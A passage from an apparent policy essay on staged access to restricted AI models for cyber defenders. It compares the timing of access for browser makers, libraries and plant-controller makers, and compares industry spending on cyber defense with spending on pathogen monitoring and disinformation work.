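|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | 100 million | 25% of flaws a month | 50 million | 100 million |
| Volunteer library | 400 million | 5% a month | 40 million | 120 million |
| The same library with paid help | 400 million | 15% a month | 120 million | 360 million |
| Maker of plant controllers | 50 million | 25% a month, after 4 months of testing | 0 | 25 million |

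The browser maker should get access before the unaided library if only two months are left, because the browser maker works fast, but the library should go first if there are six. Paying people to help the library does more than any change in the order, which is a reason to include money for repairs with every offer of access.

The controller maker has the lowest score in both cases, but it loses the largest share of its score when access is delayed. If attackers need six months and the developer admits the maker two months late, the maker's score falls from 25 million to zero. An owner that needs a long time to test a repair should therefore get the model early, or not expect much from it. Anthropic added most of its power and water organisations eight weeks after its launch partners, though they probably needed the extra time more than Google did.

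A developer could also announce in advance when it will widen access, so that applicants know how long they have to wait. For example, it might open a tier to all verified defenders once an independent tester finds that an open-weight model is no more than two months behind the restricted one. By then the developer will usually have a stronger model to restrict, and the same questions will arise about that model.

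### Cyber defense and the other defenses

OpenAI's $1 billion programme and Anthropic's main pledges ($100 million and $35 million in credits, and $4 million in donations) total about $1.14 billion for cyber defense. In sewage monitoring, the foundation grant to the Nucleic Acid Observatory, the two grants to Scripps Research and the British government's new funding total roughly $9 million, less than 1% of that.

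The comparison exaggerates the difference in effort. It leaves out the much larger sums that governments spend on public health. Most of the cyber money is credit for the companies' own products, which costs them less than its face value and may win them paying customers, whereas the Observatory got money it could spend on staff and sequencing. But this commercial motive helps explain the gap, because many companies will pay for software security, while nobody sells cities protection from a virus that hasn't appeared yet.

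To counter disinformation, AI companies mostly contribute tools and investigations, such as Google DeepMind's SynthID, the AI systems that write notes on X and OpenAI's bans on covert accounts. These efforts have no headline budget to compare. EU law now requires part of this work, so it depends less on the companies' goodwill than the cyber programmes do.

Tiered access to models has developed furthest in cybersecurity too. Fable 5 blocks some questions about biology as well as hacking, but the Cyber Verification Program relaxes only the limits on security work. A vaccine researcher whose legitimate question Fable 5 blocks cannot use the program to get an answer.
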